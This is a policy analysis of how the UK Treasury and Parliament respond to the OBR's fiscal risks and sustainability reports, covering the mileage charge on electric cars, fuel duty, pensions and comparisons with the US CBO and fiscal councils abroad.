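A risk that appears in every edition of a register may stop attracting attention even as it grows. In 2017 the OBR judged that local councils' financial troubles would have a relatively small effect on the public finances. Between 2018 and 2025 seven councils reported that they could not balance their budgets, and by 2025, 29 had permission to use capital funds or extra borrowing for everyday costs. Councils' overspending on children with special educational needs was heading for £4.6 billion. The government had temporarily allowed councils to leave this overspending out when balancing their budgets, and later extended the exception to 2027-28. The low rating is still correct in terms of debt, because these sums are much less than 1 per cent of GDP. But a scale that measures only debt gives people who depend on council services little sign of trouble.

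Some routine entries in the register describe how governments tend to behave. In 2021 the OBR noted that governments tended to reverse welfare cuts under pressure. Four years later the government planned to save £4.8 billion a year through welfare reforms, then dropped its changes to the main disability benefit before they took effect. Governments have also tended to raise their plans for departmental budgets. Between 2010 and 2024 the average spending review added £20.5 billion a year to them. The OBR must still base each new forecast on the government's latest plans, but it can use the register to record that past governments have seldom kept to theirs.

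## The government's duty to reply and Parliament's scrutiny

The British government must publish a response to the OBR's report as a whole, although an entry in the OBR's register does not oblige anyone to act on it. The OBR describes the Treasury as legally committed to respond under the Charter for Budget Responsibility. The Charter also contains the government's undertaking "to seek to improve sustainability over time", so the response should show how ministers are keeping that promise.

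The July 2025 report has now been through the whole process. The OBR laid it before Parliament on 8 July, a House of Commons committee questioned the OBR about it a week later, and the Treasury replied to the report on 26 November. A House of Lords committee criticised the wider system in April 2026, and the Treasury responded in June.

### How long the Treasury takes

| Report | Published | Treasury's reply | Interval |
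|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | July 2017 | 17 July 2018 | about 12 months |
| 2023 | July 2023 | November 2023 | about 4 months |
| 2024 | 12 September 2024 | 11 June 2025 | 9 months |
| 2025 | 8 July 2025 | 26 November 2025 | 4½ months |
| 2026 | 7 July 2026 | apparently none by the Budget of 28 October 2026 | over 3½ months so far |

The Treasury also answered the 2022 report, according to a footnote in HM Treasury's *Government Response to the 2023 Fiscal Risks and Sustainability Report* (2023).

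The reply to the 2024 report came out less than four weeks before the OBR published its next one, which left the OBR little time to examine the Treasury's promises. The 2023 and 2025 replies came out in the same month as the government's main autumn tax and spending decisions. Waiting until then lets the Treasury reply with decisions instead of intentions, but a reply to a July report is unlikely to get much attention on the day a chancellor announces tax changes.

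Different ministers will have to reply to the 2026 report. Andy Burnham's government took office later that July, and its chancellor, John Healey, delivered his first Budget in October, according to the Institute for Government's *Budget 2026* (2026).

### Shorter and vaguer answers

The government's first reply, in 2018, took the OBR's 57 issues one by one, so a reader could check each answer against the warning that prompted it. The 2023 reply was looser but still followed the order of the report, including the register's headings. The Treasury also repeated the report's worst number, a projection of debt at 310 per cent of GDP by 2072-73, and explained why this was 31 percentage points higher than the previous year's projection.

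Some of the 2023 answers were generous to the government. The Treasury listed full expensing, the company tax relief in the OBR's risk register, among its long-term decisions for sustainable public finances. It also took credit when the OBR lowered its estimate of the risk from a narrowing tax base. By the 2025 report the OBR considered that risk to be growing, and the Treasury's reply did not mention the subject.

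HM Treasury's *Government Response to the 2024 Fiscal Risks and Sustainability Report* (2025) names three subjects in the OBR's report: climate damage, health and the long-term projections. The Treasury discusses the first two at some length and responds to the third by describing its new fiscal rules. The document gives no figure for projected debt and does not mention that the OBR expected debt to rise without limit on unchanged policy.

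In the same document the Treasury offered £4.8 billion of savings from reforms to incapacity and disability benefits as evidence that welfare spending was becoming more sustainable. The government abandoned a central part of those reforms within about a month, and the next reply does not mention the £4.8 billion. It cites £2 billion of savings from better administration and less fraud and error, and two reviews of the benefits system. The Treasury evidently does not use a reply to account for the promises in the previous one, and doing so would be a simple improvement.

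### The reply to the 2025 report

The table lists the main contents of HM Treasury's *Government Response to the 2025 Fiscal Risks and Sustainability Report* (2025) by subject. The last three rows cover subjects that the OBR had warned about but the Treasury gave no answer on.

| Subject | Treasury's answer | Status in November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of fuel duty | Mileage charge on electric cars | New |
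| Public sector assets and liabilities | Management framework, guidance on implicit liabilities, £15 million fund | New, extending reforms of 2024 |
| Pension funds buying fewer gilts | Consultation on the Treasury bill market | New |
| Welfare | £2 billion of savings, two reviews | Savings new, reviews under way |
| State pension | Review of the pension age, commission on retirement saving | Under way |
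| Climate change | Emissions plan published in October 2025 | Already planned |
| Defence | 2.6 per cent of GDP from 2027 | Already planned |
| Health | Ten-year plan published in July 2025 | Already planned |
| Triple lock on the state pension | None | |
| Reliance on a small group of taxpayers | None | |
| Deficits of local councils | None | |

The mileage charge is the only new tax that the Treasury justifies with a finding from the report. The balance sheet measures closely match the report's main subject. They include guidance on implicit liabilities, which are private debts that the government may feel compelled to take on in a crisis, as it did when it spent £137 billion rescuing banks. But the Treasury presents the measures as a continuation of work it began in 2024, so it might well have introduced them even without the OBR's report.

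The government's reply on gilts is weak. The OBR had estimated that pension funds' demand for gilts would fall from about 30 to 15 per cent of GDP by 2070, as older schemes that promise a fixed pension close down. Replacing those buyers would raise the interest rate on government debt by about 0.8 percentage points, and cost an extra £22 billion a year even at today's level of debt. The Treasury promised in reply to consult on expanding the market for Treasury bills, loans to the government for less than a year. Issuing more bills may bring in other lenders, but it would also shorten the average life of British debt, and the Treasury cites that long average life as a protection in the same paragraph.

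The Treasury gives different reasons for the other large changes. It more than doubled the margin by which the government expected to meet its fiscal rules, on the advice of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and three British research institutes. It also followed the IMF in proposing that the OBR assess the rules only once a year. It presents new taxes on income from property, dividends and savings as a matter of fairness between workers and owners of assets. The Treasury does give the report some indirect credit by quoting the OBR's criticism that governments have generally failed to tighten policy when forecasts worsened, and pointing out that this time the government did.

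Much of the rest covers general strategy, including the importance of growth, the merits of the fiscal rules and favourable comparisons with other large economies, though the Treasury concedes that Britain has the highest borrowing costs in the G7. It also gives two figures that need context.

The first is that every extra £1 billion borrowed today will add £150 million a year to debt interest in 30 years' time. This is about right if the government borrows each year to pay the interest, at the OBR's long-run rate of 4.3 per cent. But the economy will by then be about three times as large in cash terms, so the burden would be equivalent to roughly £50 million a year now.

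The second figure comes from the OBR's 2024 report, in which productivity growth of 2.5 per cent a year could keep debt below 100 per cent of GDP for half a century. The Treasury gives this as a reason for protecting public investment. After ten years, growth at that rate would make output about 11 per cent higher than growth at the 1.4 per cent in the OBR's present baseline. The Treasury also quotes the OBR's estimate that the government's policies will add a little over 0.6 per cent over the same period. In the hearing recorded in the House of Lords Economic Affairs Committee's *OBR* (2026), David Miles of the OBR put the growth needed to hold debt steady at about 2.2 per cent, and agreed that governments would also have to avoid spending all the proceeds.

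The most serious gap in the Treasury's reply is the triple lock, because the OBR had reported how far its cost was overrunning the original estimate. On pensions, the reply covers private saving and the state pension age, but not how fast the state pension rises. Ministers had promised to keep the lock for the whole Parliament, which probably explains the omission. A government can reasonably decide that the policy is worth its cost, and a formal reply is an obvious place to defend that decision.

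### The committee hearings

The chancellor told Parliament in a written statement on 8 July 2025 that the OBR's report was an important part of the government's management of fiscal risk. Parallel Parliament's *Tuesday 8th July 2025* (2025), a copy of that day's proceedings, also shows the opposition already using the report. Baroness Neville-Rolfe, a Conservative peer, quoted its judgement that the public finances were in a "relatively vulnerable position", and said that Britain ranked sixth among 36 advanced economies for debt, fifth for the deficit and third for borrowing costs.

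The House of Commons hearing on 15 July went into more detail. Members asked three OBR witnesses 59 questions on subjects including gilts, fuel duty, disability benefits and water companies, according to the transcript, the Treasury Committee's *Office for Budget Responsibility Fiscal Risks and Sustainability Report* (2025). The discussion of water companies raised a problem with the government's debt rule. If official statisticians moved the companies into the public sector, the government's measure would include their debts but not their pipes and reservoirs. Richard Hughes, then the OBR's chair, thought this would raise the level of liabilities without much affecting whether they were rising or falling, which is what the rule tests.

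The OBR had warned that disability and incapacity benefits could cost £12 billion more than forecast by 2029-30 if claims kept growing as fast as they had since the pandemic. At the hearing, John Glen, a Conservative member, asked whether it had costed any options that would ease the pressure. Hughes replied that the law forbids the OBR to suggest alternatives to government policy. The ban helps to keep the OBR out of party politics, but it also means that OBR witnesses cannot propose remedies to committees.

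Ministers can propose remedies, but none gave evidence that day, and the Treasury did not reply for another four months. By the time the Lords held a hearing on the subject in July 2026, the OBR had published another report, and again all the witnesses came from the OBR. Neither session could therefore test the Treasury's answer to the 2025 report. A committee would probably learn more by waiting for the reply and then questioning a Treasury minister about what it left out.

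The House of Lords Economic Affairs Committee came closer to this in its inquiry into the fiscal rules. It questioned James Murray, then the minister in charge of public spending, on 3 February 2026 (*The UK's fiscal framework*, 2026) and published its report, *Fortifying the fiscal framework* (2026), on 28 April.

*Fortifying the fiscal framework report published* (2026), Wired-Gov's copy of the committee's announcement, summarises the findings. The committee thought politicians paid too much attention to whether the government was meeting its rules in the short term and too little to long-term trends. A government can meet the debt rule with promises it never carries out, because the target year keeps moving. The committee therefore wanted a further commitment that, in normal times, debt in the third year of the forecast would be lower than in the first. It also wanted much larger safety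 margins, which chancellors would not treat as a "piggy bank". Parliament's record dates HM Treasury's *Government response to the Economic Affairs Committee Fourth Report* (2026) to 24 June, eight weeks after the committee reported. The Treasury took at least twice as long over each reply to the OBR listed in the table.

Investment Week's *OBR cuts fiscal headroom to £15bn by 2029/30 after Middle East shock* (2026) reports that the safety margin for 2029-30 fell from £23.6 billion in March to £15 billion at the October 2026 Budget. Healey said he had chosen to use some of it to absorb the effects of the war with Iran, and that this was what a buffer was for. He has a point, since the margin exists to cover events like energy shocks. But less than a year after the Treasury presented a larger margin as its answer on resilience, the OBR again judged the margin small compared with the risks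 (Hall-Strutt, 2026, *Rising energy prices and interest rates drive higher government borrowing*).

### The Lords hearing of July 2026

The committee had also recommended that the OBR's report get more publicity. Its chair, Lord Wood, opened the 21 July hearing by saying members were leading by example. Tom Josephs of the OBR said his office was looking for other ways to raise the report's profile.

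Lord Butler asked whether the government's medium-term targets created a false sense of security. Josephs said that the current plan was roughly the minimum consistent with sustainable public finances, and agreed that it would not be enough in the long term. The Treasury had based much of its reassurance the previous November on that plan. Josephs said governments had planned similar reductions in borrowing every year since the pandemic, but borrowing had stayed at around 5 per cent of GDP. If this plan also failed, he said, debt would begin its unsustainable rise in the 2030s instead of the 2040s.

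He also called the scenario with a major shock roughly every ten years a more plausible central case than the baseline. This was striking from one of the report's authors, because most public discussion is about the baseline.

Lord Prentis asked whether any government had dealt with a problem of this size without being forced to by a crisis. Josephs accepted that many had acted only in a crisis, but gave Britain after 1945 as an exception. Its debt fell for about three decades, helped by fast growth, low interest rates, a growing workforce and cuts in defence spending. He acknowledged that Britain has none of these advantages now. Miles thought that governments would have to be honest with voters about the risks, because another party would always promise that sacrifices were unnecessary.

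Parliament's influence is easier to see in the OBR's reports than in the Treasury's replies. Advice from the Lords committee and the 2025 external review contributed to the 2026 edition's focus on long-term sustainability. For the 2027 edition, the OBR is considering covering the cost of adapting to climate change and studying education spending in detail, and Josephs told the committee that the OBR was open to other ideas.

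### The United States

The United States appears to have no equivalent duty. The CBO works for Congress, which writes the tax and spending laws, so Congress would have to reply formally to a report it had itself received. Its two chambers often disagree, and neither could answer for the president. In Britain, the Treasury prepares the Budget for a government that can normally get it through the House of Commons, so one ministry can answer for both taxes and spending.

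The difference matters most when politicians want to avoid a subject. Members of Congress can ignore the CBO's long-term projections without leaving a record of it. The Treasury can also avoid discussing the triple lock, but it has to publish a response, and anyone can compare that with the OBR's report and see the omission.

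## Whether the reports have changed policy in Britain and the United States

Anyone can check whether the Treasury has responded to an OBR report, but it is harder to tell whether the report changed policy. The evidence is convincing only if the warning was published before the decision, the decision addressed the problem in the warning, and officials connected the two in a statement or document. Few tax and spending decisions in either country meet all three conditions.

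Even a decision that meets these criteria may owe little to the report. Ministers like to cite an independent office to justify unpopular decisions they want to make for other reasons. Treasury economists can see the same trends, and parliamentary committees and research institutes often give the same warnings. A report can also have effects that leave no record, for example if an official uses it to talk a minister out of an expensive promise. Nobody can know what governments would have done over the past fifteen years without the OBR, so the documents can suggest how likely its influence is but cannot prove it.

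### The mileage charge on electric cars

The best British candidate for a policy that the reports may have influenced is the tax on electric cars that the government announced in November 2025 to replace part of the revenue from fuel duty. Fuel duty, charged on each litre of petrol and diesel, raised £24.4 billion in 2024-25. It comes to about 6p a mile, or £480 a year, for the average car. Electric cars use no petrol or diesel, and government policy is that all new cars should be zero-emission by 2035, so the revenue will disappear on a fairly predictable schedule.

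The OBR has warned about the loss of motoring taxes since at least 2021, when its *Fiscal risks report* listed it among the largest costs of net zero. In 2023 the OBR put the loss at £13 billion a year by 2030. In July 2025 it judged that falling fuel duty would cost the public finances more than any other part of the move to net zero, and HM Treasury quoted that judgement in its reply that November.

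Ministers dealt with a smaller part of the problem first. In November 2022 the chancellor, Jeremy Hunt, announced that electric cars would start paying vehicle excise duty, the annual tax on owning a car, from April 2025, citing an OBR forecast that half of all new vehicles would be electric by then. The electric share did rise, but the forecast was much too high, since only one in four new cars sold in October 2025 was electric. The standard rate is £200 in 2026-27, according to the House of Commons Library's *Budget 2026 and Finance Bill 2026-27*. It is the same however far the car travels, so it does not replace fuel duty.

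Under the new charge, drivers will pay 3p a mile for a fully electric car and 1.5p for a plug-in hybrid, which also burns petrol, from April 2028. They will estimate their mileage for the year ahead when they renew their vehicle excise duty and settle any difference from their actual mileage later. The UK government wrote in its *Consultation on the Introduction of Electric Vehicle Excise Duty (eVED)* (2025), published on the day of the announcement, that the OBR's 2025 report had identified the decline in fuel duty as a substantial risk to the public finances. The case therefore meets all three conditions, and the decision came less than five months after the report.

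There are other explanations, however. The Treasury had made the same point about lost revenue in its 2021 review of net zero, and the House of Commons Transport Committee called for a replacement for fuel duty in early 2022. The House of Commons Library notes that successive governments had considered the question and that suggestions included charging by the mile. *The introduction of Electric Vehicle Excise Duty (eVED)* (2026), the UK government's response to the consultation, mentions a review of foreign schemes and detailed study of a range of options. Some of that work probably began before July 2025.

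The government also needed money. Its borrowing rule applied to 2029-30, when it expects the charge to raise £1.4 billion, according to the UK government's *Electric Vehicle Excise Duty (eVED)* (2026). Ministers presented the charge to the public mainly as a matter of fairness between drivers. The OBR's most likely contribution was to publish an official figure for the loss year after year, so that by 2025 the chancellor did not have to argue that the problem existed.

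### Why the charge replaces only a quarter of the loss

The OBR expects the charge to make up for about a quarter of the fuel duty lost in the switch to electric vehicles. Drivers of electric cars will pay half as much per mile as drivers of petrol cars pay in fuel duty, and electric vans and lorries will be exempt. Vans and lorries now contribute about 35 per cent of fuel duty, so charging half the rate on the other 65 per cent would replace about a third of the revenue. The proportion falls further because the government plans to raise the charge only in line with consumer prices, which grow more slowly than the economy. The OBR estimates that the charge would offset around a third of the loss if it rose with earnings instead.

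By the 2070s the charge would raise roughly 0.2 per cent of GDP, while health spending in the same projection rises by 5.1 per cent of GDP. The charge does respond to a long-term warning, but it addresses one of the smaller pressures in the OBR's report.

The tax is expected to contribute even less in its early years. The government expects it to raise £4.4 billion in the first three years, but has said it will spend about 80 per cent of that on grants for electric cars, charging points and other support for the industry, which leaves about £0.9 billion for everything else. The government probably had to promise this spending to get the tax accepted. In November 2025 the OBR estimated that the tax and the related measures together would reduce electric car sales by around 120,000 up to 2030-31, or 2 per cent of the total it expected.

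### Whether the charge has survived

The charge has so far survived a public consultation and changes of prime minister and chancellor. The consultation drew 5,133 responses, 92 per cent of them from individuals. The government responded in July 2026 by dropping a proposal for extra mileage checks on cars less than three years old and by simplifying the rules for companies with large fleets. It kept the rates and the starting date.

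The Association of Fleet Professionals had asked for a delay until 2030, and the software company FleetCheck suggested that Andy Burnham's new government could reconsider the tax. Business Motoring's *Autumn Budget 2026* (2026) reported that John Healey, the new chancellor, did not mention any changes in his October Budget speech.

According to Fakti's *Electric Vehicle Excise Duty! UK introduces mileage-based tax for electric vehicles*, though, the government has drafted legislation for a future finance bill but has not introduced it. Until Parliament passes it, the charge is a firm plan that any chancellor could still easily withdraw.

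### Fuel duty itself

While the OBR was warning about the loss of fuel duty revenue, governments were reducing the tax themselves. By the OBR's count, they have postponed its annual rise with inflation for 15 consecutive years. In March 2022 the government also cut the rate by 5p a litre after Russia's invasion of Ukraine pushed up pump prices. The cut was supposed to last 12 months.

Governments have extended the 5p cut ever since. Keir Starmer's government planned to start raising the duty in September 2026, then postponed this until the end of December. In October Healey extended the cut again, until at least July 2027, and cancelled the increase due in January, Business Motoring reports. Diesel cost nearly £2 a litre because of the war with Iran, so he had a reasonable excuse, as most of his predecessors did. A rule will rarely take effect if a government can suspend it whenever fuel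 is expensive, a popular newspaper objects or an election is near.

Fuel duty is now 52.95p a litre. Based on receipts in 2024-25, a 5p cut costs the government roughly £2.3 billion a year, more than the £1.9 billion that the new mileage charge will raise in 2030-31.

The OBR projects that if governments never raise fuel duty again, receipts will fall to 0.1 per cent of GDP by about 2042-43, three years earlier than in its baseline. The freeze could also undermine the mileage charge for electric cars. The government has promised that their drivers will pay about half as much per mile as drivers of petrol cars, but from 2029 the electric rate will rise with prices. With inflation at 2 per cent, the charge would rise from 3p to about 3.7p a mile after ten years, while a frozen fuel duty would still cost about 6p a mile, or less if engines became more efficient. A later chancellor would be under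 pressure to freeze both.

### Pensions and benefits

The triple lock is the clearest case of governments declining to act on repeated warnings. The coalition government adopted it in 2010, and the OBR has since reported that it will cost about three times the original estimate by 2029-30. The Conservatives' 2017 manifesto proposed dropping the guaranteed minimum rise of 2.5 per cent from 2020. The party then lost its majority, for many reasons, and kept the guarantee as part of a deal with the Democratic Unionist Party, whose votes it needed in Parliament.

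In 2022-23 the government suspended the link to earnings for one year, because workers returning from furlough had made average pay appear to jump by about 8 per cent. It presented the suspension as a correction for a statistical distortion and restored the full triple lock the following year, when inflation raised pensions by 10.1 per cent. At the 2024 election both main parties promised to keep the lock. The OBR's figures have informed this debate for years, but they have not made it politically easier to slow the growth of about twelve million pensioners' incomes.

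The winter fuel payment, worth up to £300 a year to pensioner households, shows how hard it can be to cut pensioners' benefits, even for a small saving. In July 2024 the chancellor, Rachel Reeves, restricted it to the poorest pensioners to save about £1.5 billion a year. She justified the cut by the immediate state of the budget, so it was not a response to a long-term report. The government quickly lost support, and in June 2025 it restored the payment to everyone over the pension age with an income of up to £35,000. The Treasury expected to keep a saving of around £450 million.

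The OBR's 2023 report examined the cost of ill health among people of working age, and the Treasury's reply of 11 June 2025 cited planned savings of £4.8 billion a year from cutting disability benefits. On that day the reforms met all three conditions for a policy success, as the mileage charge did five months later. But more than 100 Labour members of Parliament opposed the bill, and on 1 July the government removed the changes to the main disability benefit during the debate. Anyone who had counted the reforms as a success on 11 June would have been wrong within three weeks. The mileage charge has lasted longer, but it is also too early to count it as a success until drivers begin to pay.

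### The state pension age

Governments have been more willing to raise the pension age. Britain's state pension age is rising from 66 to 67 between 2026 and 2028. The government announced this change in November 2011, four months after the OBR's first long-term report. The report may have helped to speed up the increase, but Parliament had already legislated in 2007, three years before the OBR existed, for the age to reach 68 by the 2040s.

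The record since then is mixed. The Pensions Act 2014 requires governments to review the pension age regularly. In 2017 John Cridland, who led the independent part of the first review, recommended bringing the rise to 68 forward to between 2037 and 2039 and ending the triple lock. Ministers kept the triple lock and accepted the earlier date, but they have never put that date into law. In the second review, in 2023, Baroness Neville-Rolfe recommended 2041 to 2043, and the government postponed its decision until after the next election. Its successor launched a third review in July 2025.

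The duty to review the state pension age thus keeps it under consideration but lets ministers postpone a decision. The OBR's baseline assumes that the rise to 68 will follow the dates ministers announced in 2017, so its projection includes savings that Parliament has not approved. If the rise happened only when current law requires, pension spending in the late 2030s and early 2040s would be higher than the OBR projects.

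People accept changes to the pension age more readily than cuts to the pension itself, probably because they get so much notice. A person who will reach 68 in 2038 was 47 when ministers accepted Cridland's date. But women born in the 1950s, whose pension age rose from 60 to 66, campaigned for years, arguing that the government had told them too late.

### The OBR's verdict in 2025 and the next Budget

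In its July 2025 report, the OBR wrote that efforts to put the public finances on a more sustainable footing had met with only "limited and temporary success" in recent years. It found that governments had reversed planned tax rises and, more importantly, abandoned planned spending cuts. When forecasts worsened, they had generally not tightened policy to compensate.

In its reply, the Treasury claimed to have broken that habit in the November 2025 Budget, whose measures more than made up for a worse forecast from 2029-30. But the largest share of the improvement was due several years after the Budget, and it would become clear whether the change was lasting when the forecast next worsened.

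That happened in October 2026. The war with Iran had raised interest rates since the spring, and the Treasury's Budget document put the extra cost of government debt at an average of £14 billion a year. Healey rejected broad tax rises and let most of the cost add to borrowing. Valentin Boboc, chief economist at the Institute of Economic Affairs, a free-market think tank, compared the OBR's March and October forecasts in *Five lessons from the OBR forecasts* (2026). He found that borrowing would be £17.7 billion higher in 2026-27, £15.5 billion higher in 2027-28 and £13.5 billion higher in 2028-29. He attributes most of the increase to changes in the underlying forecast and some to new policy. LBC's *Inflation to surge beyond forecasts as UK economy set for growth slowdown* (2026) reports that the increase averages about £11 billion a year from 2028-29 onwards.

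The Treasury says the Budget's new measures pay for themselves over the forecast as a whole. They include £2.6 billion of help with household energy bills, paid for by higher taxes on banks, gambling, savers and landlords, according to Cyprus Mail's *Chancellor offers billions of pounds of help for households* (2026). The government therefore funded its new promises but did not compensate for the worse forecast, a practice the OBR had criticised fifteen months earlier.

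Healey's defence that a buffer is there to be used is convincing for a temporary shock, but weaker for a rise in interest costs that the Treasury expects to continue. The buffer can cover such a rise only once, and a government that wants to rebuild the buffer will still have to raise taxes or cut spending. The Treasury plans to rebuild it to £22 billion in 2030-31.

Borrowing is still forecast to fall steeply, from 4.2 per cent of GDP in 2026-27 to 1.8 per cent in 2030-31, according to figures in Investment Week. Net debt peaks at about 97 per cent of GDP in 2028-29 and ends the forecast at 96 per cent. Reeves and Healey both kept 2029-30 as the year to balance day-to-day spending with revenue, so Boboc exaggerates in claiming that every Budget puts off balancing the books by another year. But most of the planned improvement is still to come, as it was in earlier plans that governments failed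 to carry out.

### Long-term projections and American budget laws

The American test is simpler, because Congress both receives the CBO's projections and passes the laws. The table pairs five of the CBO's long-term warnings with the main budget law that followed each one. It leaves out emergency laws passed during the financial crisis and the pandemic. The estimates date from the time of each law, and some include interest, so only their direction and rough size are comparable.

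| CBO's long-term projection | Main budget law that followed | Estimated effect on deficits over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 2000: unsustainable even if Congress saved every surplus | Tax cuts of 2001 | about $1.35 trillion higher |
| 2010: debt of about 185% of GDP in 2035 if existing policies continued | Budget Control Act 2011 | about $2.1 trillion lower |
| March 2017: debt of 150% of GDP in 2047 | Tax Cuts and Jobs Act 2017 | about $1.5 trillion higher |
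| July 2022: debt of 185% of GDP in 2052 | Fiscal Responsibility Act 2023 | about $1.5 trillion lower |
| March 2025: debt of 156% of GDP in 2055 | Tax and spending act of July 2025 | about $3.4 trillion higher |

Congress did pass laws to reduce deficits in 2011 and 2023, both after disputes over the debt limit, the legal ceiling on federal borrowing. Each time, a Republican majority in the House of Representatives refused to raise the limit without spending cuts, and the government came within days or weeks of being unable to pay its bills. Members cared about long-term debt and quoted official projections, but the deadline forced the agreement. Congress raised the 2011 law's spending caps four times, in 2013, 2015, 2018 and 2019, which reversed much of the saving in the areas the caps covered.

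The tax act of 2025 is the strongest evidence that better information is not enough to change policy. Congress passed it about three months after the CBO published its long-term projections, and the CBO had also published estimates of the bill's cost. The new law was a leading cause of the 16-point rise in the office's next projection of debt in 2055. The Peter G. Peterson Foundation calls it the most expensive law of its type in recent history and points out that lawmakers could have used the same bill to improve the outlook.

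They passed the bill through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate approve budget laws with a simple majority instead of the usual 60 votes out of 100. Congress created it in the same 1974 act that set up the CBO and used it in the 1980s and 1990s mainly to cut deficits. Since 2001 Congress has used it four times for large tax cuts.

Republican senators also changed the baseline used to measure the bill's cost. Against current law, the CBO's usual baseline, extending the 2017 tax cuts costs trillions of dollars. The senators measured the bill against current policy instead, and on that basis the extension costs nothing. The choice between these two definitions of unchanged policy, which can look like a technical matter in a fifty-year projection, let them claim that the bill reduced deficits. The CBO published estimates on both bases, so Congress still had the conventional figure.

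### A commission that came close

Commissions have been the other American response to long-term projections. In January 2010 the Senate voted 53 to 46 for a commission whose proposals Congress would have had to vote on, short of the 60 votes needed. President Obama then set one up by executive order. Its 18 members, led by the former senator Alan Simpson and Erskine Bowles, a former White House chief of staff, based their work partly on the CBO's projections. In December 2010 they published a plan that would have cut deficits by nearly $4 trillion over the decade through lower spending and higher taxes.

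The commission's rules required 14 votes to send the plan to Congress, and 11 members supported it. In 2012 the House rejected a budget based on the plan by 382 votes to 38. Documents show that the plan was a response to the earlier warning, but no decision followed. The House Budget Committee approved a bill for another commission in January 2024, but that Congress ended without passing it. A new commission would face the same difficulty, because only Congress can change the law and many of its members have promised never to support the measures they would have to pass.

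### Whether debt would be higher without the reports

A rising debt ratio does not show that the reports have failed, because governments might have borrowed even more without them. Recessions, wars and pandemics also push up debt. According to the OBR, the rise in British government debt over the past two decades was one of the largest of any advanced economy as a share of GDP. But the OBR did not exist for the first few of those years, and the financial crisis and the pandemic account for much of the increase.

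One episode in Britain tests the defence a little. In September 2022 the government of Liz Truss announced about £45 billion of tax cuts without publishing an OBR forecast. Gilt yields jumped, the Bank of England had to buy gilts to protect pension funds, and within a month the government had withdrawn most of the cuts. Investors had other worries, including the cost of energy subsidies, but the missing forecast was a common complaint. Parliament has since passed a law, the "fiscal lock", that requires an OBR assessment of any large package of tax or spending measures. This is decent evidence that the OBR restrains ministers through its five-year forecasts.

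The Truss episode is much weaker evidence for the effect of the fifty-year projections. The government had no long-term report to reply to that month, and investors reacted to borrowing over the next few years. The OBR's long-term warnings about health spending and pensions have never caused anything similar. The defence that the reports prevented something worse is also impossible to refute if it relies only on total debt, since someone can always imagine a worse outcome. Individual decisions are a better test, because one can see what ministers knew and did. On that test, the long-term reports have one clear but small British success and several clear failures that are much larger.

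### What the successes share

With the mileage charge, the higher pension age and each of the two American spending laws, politicians had a single measure to vote on instead of a general duty to reduce debt. People also had years to prepare for the mileage charge and the higher pension age. Any pattern drawn from so few cases is tentative.

The mileage charge and fuel duty make the most useful comparison, because the OBR warned about both and the same chancellors were responsible for both in the same years. Ministers were prepared to introduce the mileage charge from a future date, and it will fall on about 5.6 million vehicles in its first year. A rise in fuel duty would affect almost all other motorists the next time they filled the tank, and ministers have refused to raise it for 15 years.

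Revenue within the five-year forecast also seems to have mattered. The mileage charge begins to raise money before 2029-30, so a measure aimed at the 2040s also helped the chancellor to meet a fiscal rule for this decade. Ending the triple lock would slow growth in the state pension, but it would save little in the first few years and most of the savings would come after 2050, while the chancellor would face all of the anger at once. Pressure from long-term reports is therefore likely to work best where a measure also helps to meet a short-term target, and to fail where the benefits are only long-term.

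The timing of the mileage charge is awkward because drivers will start paying it in April 2028 and the next general election must take place by August 2029.

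## Other countries, and rules that act automatically on a projection

Britain and the United States both leave the response to a long-term report to politicians, who may choose not to act. Experience in other countries makes it possible to test two alternatives. Some countries give projections a larger place in the budget process, and a few have passed laws that change pensions automatically when a specified figure changes, so that politicians don't have to keep making the same unpopular decision.

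### Evidence from twelve countries

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, reviewed the long-term projections of 12 countries in *Fiscal Futures, Institutional Budget Reforms, and Their Effects* (2009). By then 20 member countries were preparing such projections, up from a couple in the mid-1990s.

The OECD looked for two signs that projections influenced policy: governments using them to work out the long-term cost of new policies, and a bad projection setting off some action. It found the first in Norway and Sweden, and Australia had promised to do the same. It found no case of the second in any of the 12 countries. No projection had led to automatic cuts, shaped a fiscal rule, or even prompted a study meant to end in a decision. The favourable evidence was anecdotal. In Norway, for example, the projections gave politicians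 a shared set of figures for arguing about pensions and immigration.

The review is old, and most of the reports it covered were less than ten years old at the time. The OECD thought it was almost certainly too early to judge their effect.

### Evidence on fiscal councils

Researchers have since paid more attention to fiscal councils such as the OBR and the CBO. The OECD's *Independent fiscal institutions* reports that 29 of the OECD's 38 members have at least one. It also scores national councils on their capacity to argue publicly for sustainable budgets, and the average score is 1.8 out of 4.

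Beetsma, Debrun and colleagues (2018), in *Independent Fiscal Councils*, studied 27 EU countries, using the budget plans that governments have submitted to the EU since 1999. They compared each country with itself over time and removed the effect of shocks that hit all countries in the same year. When a country had a fiscal council, the average error in its primary balance forecasts was smaller by about 1.1 per cent of GDP, roughly two-thirds of the average error in the sample. Governments also did better against their spending and deficit limits, by about 1 per cent of GDP, but no better against debt limits. Most of these results are statistically significant only at the weakest conventional level.

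Stricter fiscal rules were associated with more optimistic forecasts, which suggests that some governments met tight limits on paper by forecasting too optimistically. When the researchers allowed for forecast errors, fiscal councils no longer had a significant separate effect on compliance. Councils therefore seem to help governments keep to their rules mainly by making it harder to submit an overly optimistic forecast.

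All such comparisons may credit a council with an improvement that would have happened anyway, because a government that has already decided to control its borrowing may create a council as part of that decision. Comparing each country with itself over time accounts for countries that have always been careful, but not for a country that becomes careful and sets up a council in the same few years. EU law offered a possible test, because it pushed many governments into creating councils they might not have chosen. Beetsma and colleagues tried to separate these councils from those that governments chose to create, but had too few cases to get a reliable answer.

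*¿Los consejos fiscales inciden en la gestión de las finanzas públicas nacionales?* (Marcano, Sánchez and Puente, 2024) compared each country that created a fiscal council with a weighted average of countries without one. The average had closely matched the country's debt and deficits until the council was created. The comparison covered the council's first five years of work, using data from 1995 to 2020 for 76 countries on debt and 46 on deficits. A few estimates showed a better primary balance, but most showed no significant effect on debt or deficits. Five years is a short time for a council to affect debt, and the results don't rule out a modest benefit.

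Some evidence is more encouraging. *Do fiscal councils reduce fiscal policy procyclicality?* covers 35 advanced economies between 1990 and 2020, and allows for the possibility that the same conditions produce both councils and better budgets. Strong, independent and well-funded councils appear to reduce governments' tendency to spend freely in booms and tighten in recessions. The benefit was especially relevant in countries with weak governance, which is hard to explain if councils are only a sign that a country was already well run.

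Eichengreen and Gupta, in *The IMF's Advice on Fiscal Rules and Institutions*, reviewed this research for the IMF's evaluation office and judged it broadly favourable to fiscal councils, with much depending on their design. They also criticised an earlier IMF paper for warning that councils work only where politicians already value discipline, without considering that having a council might simply be a sign of those values.

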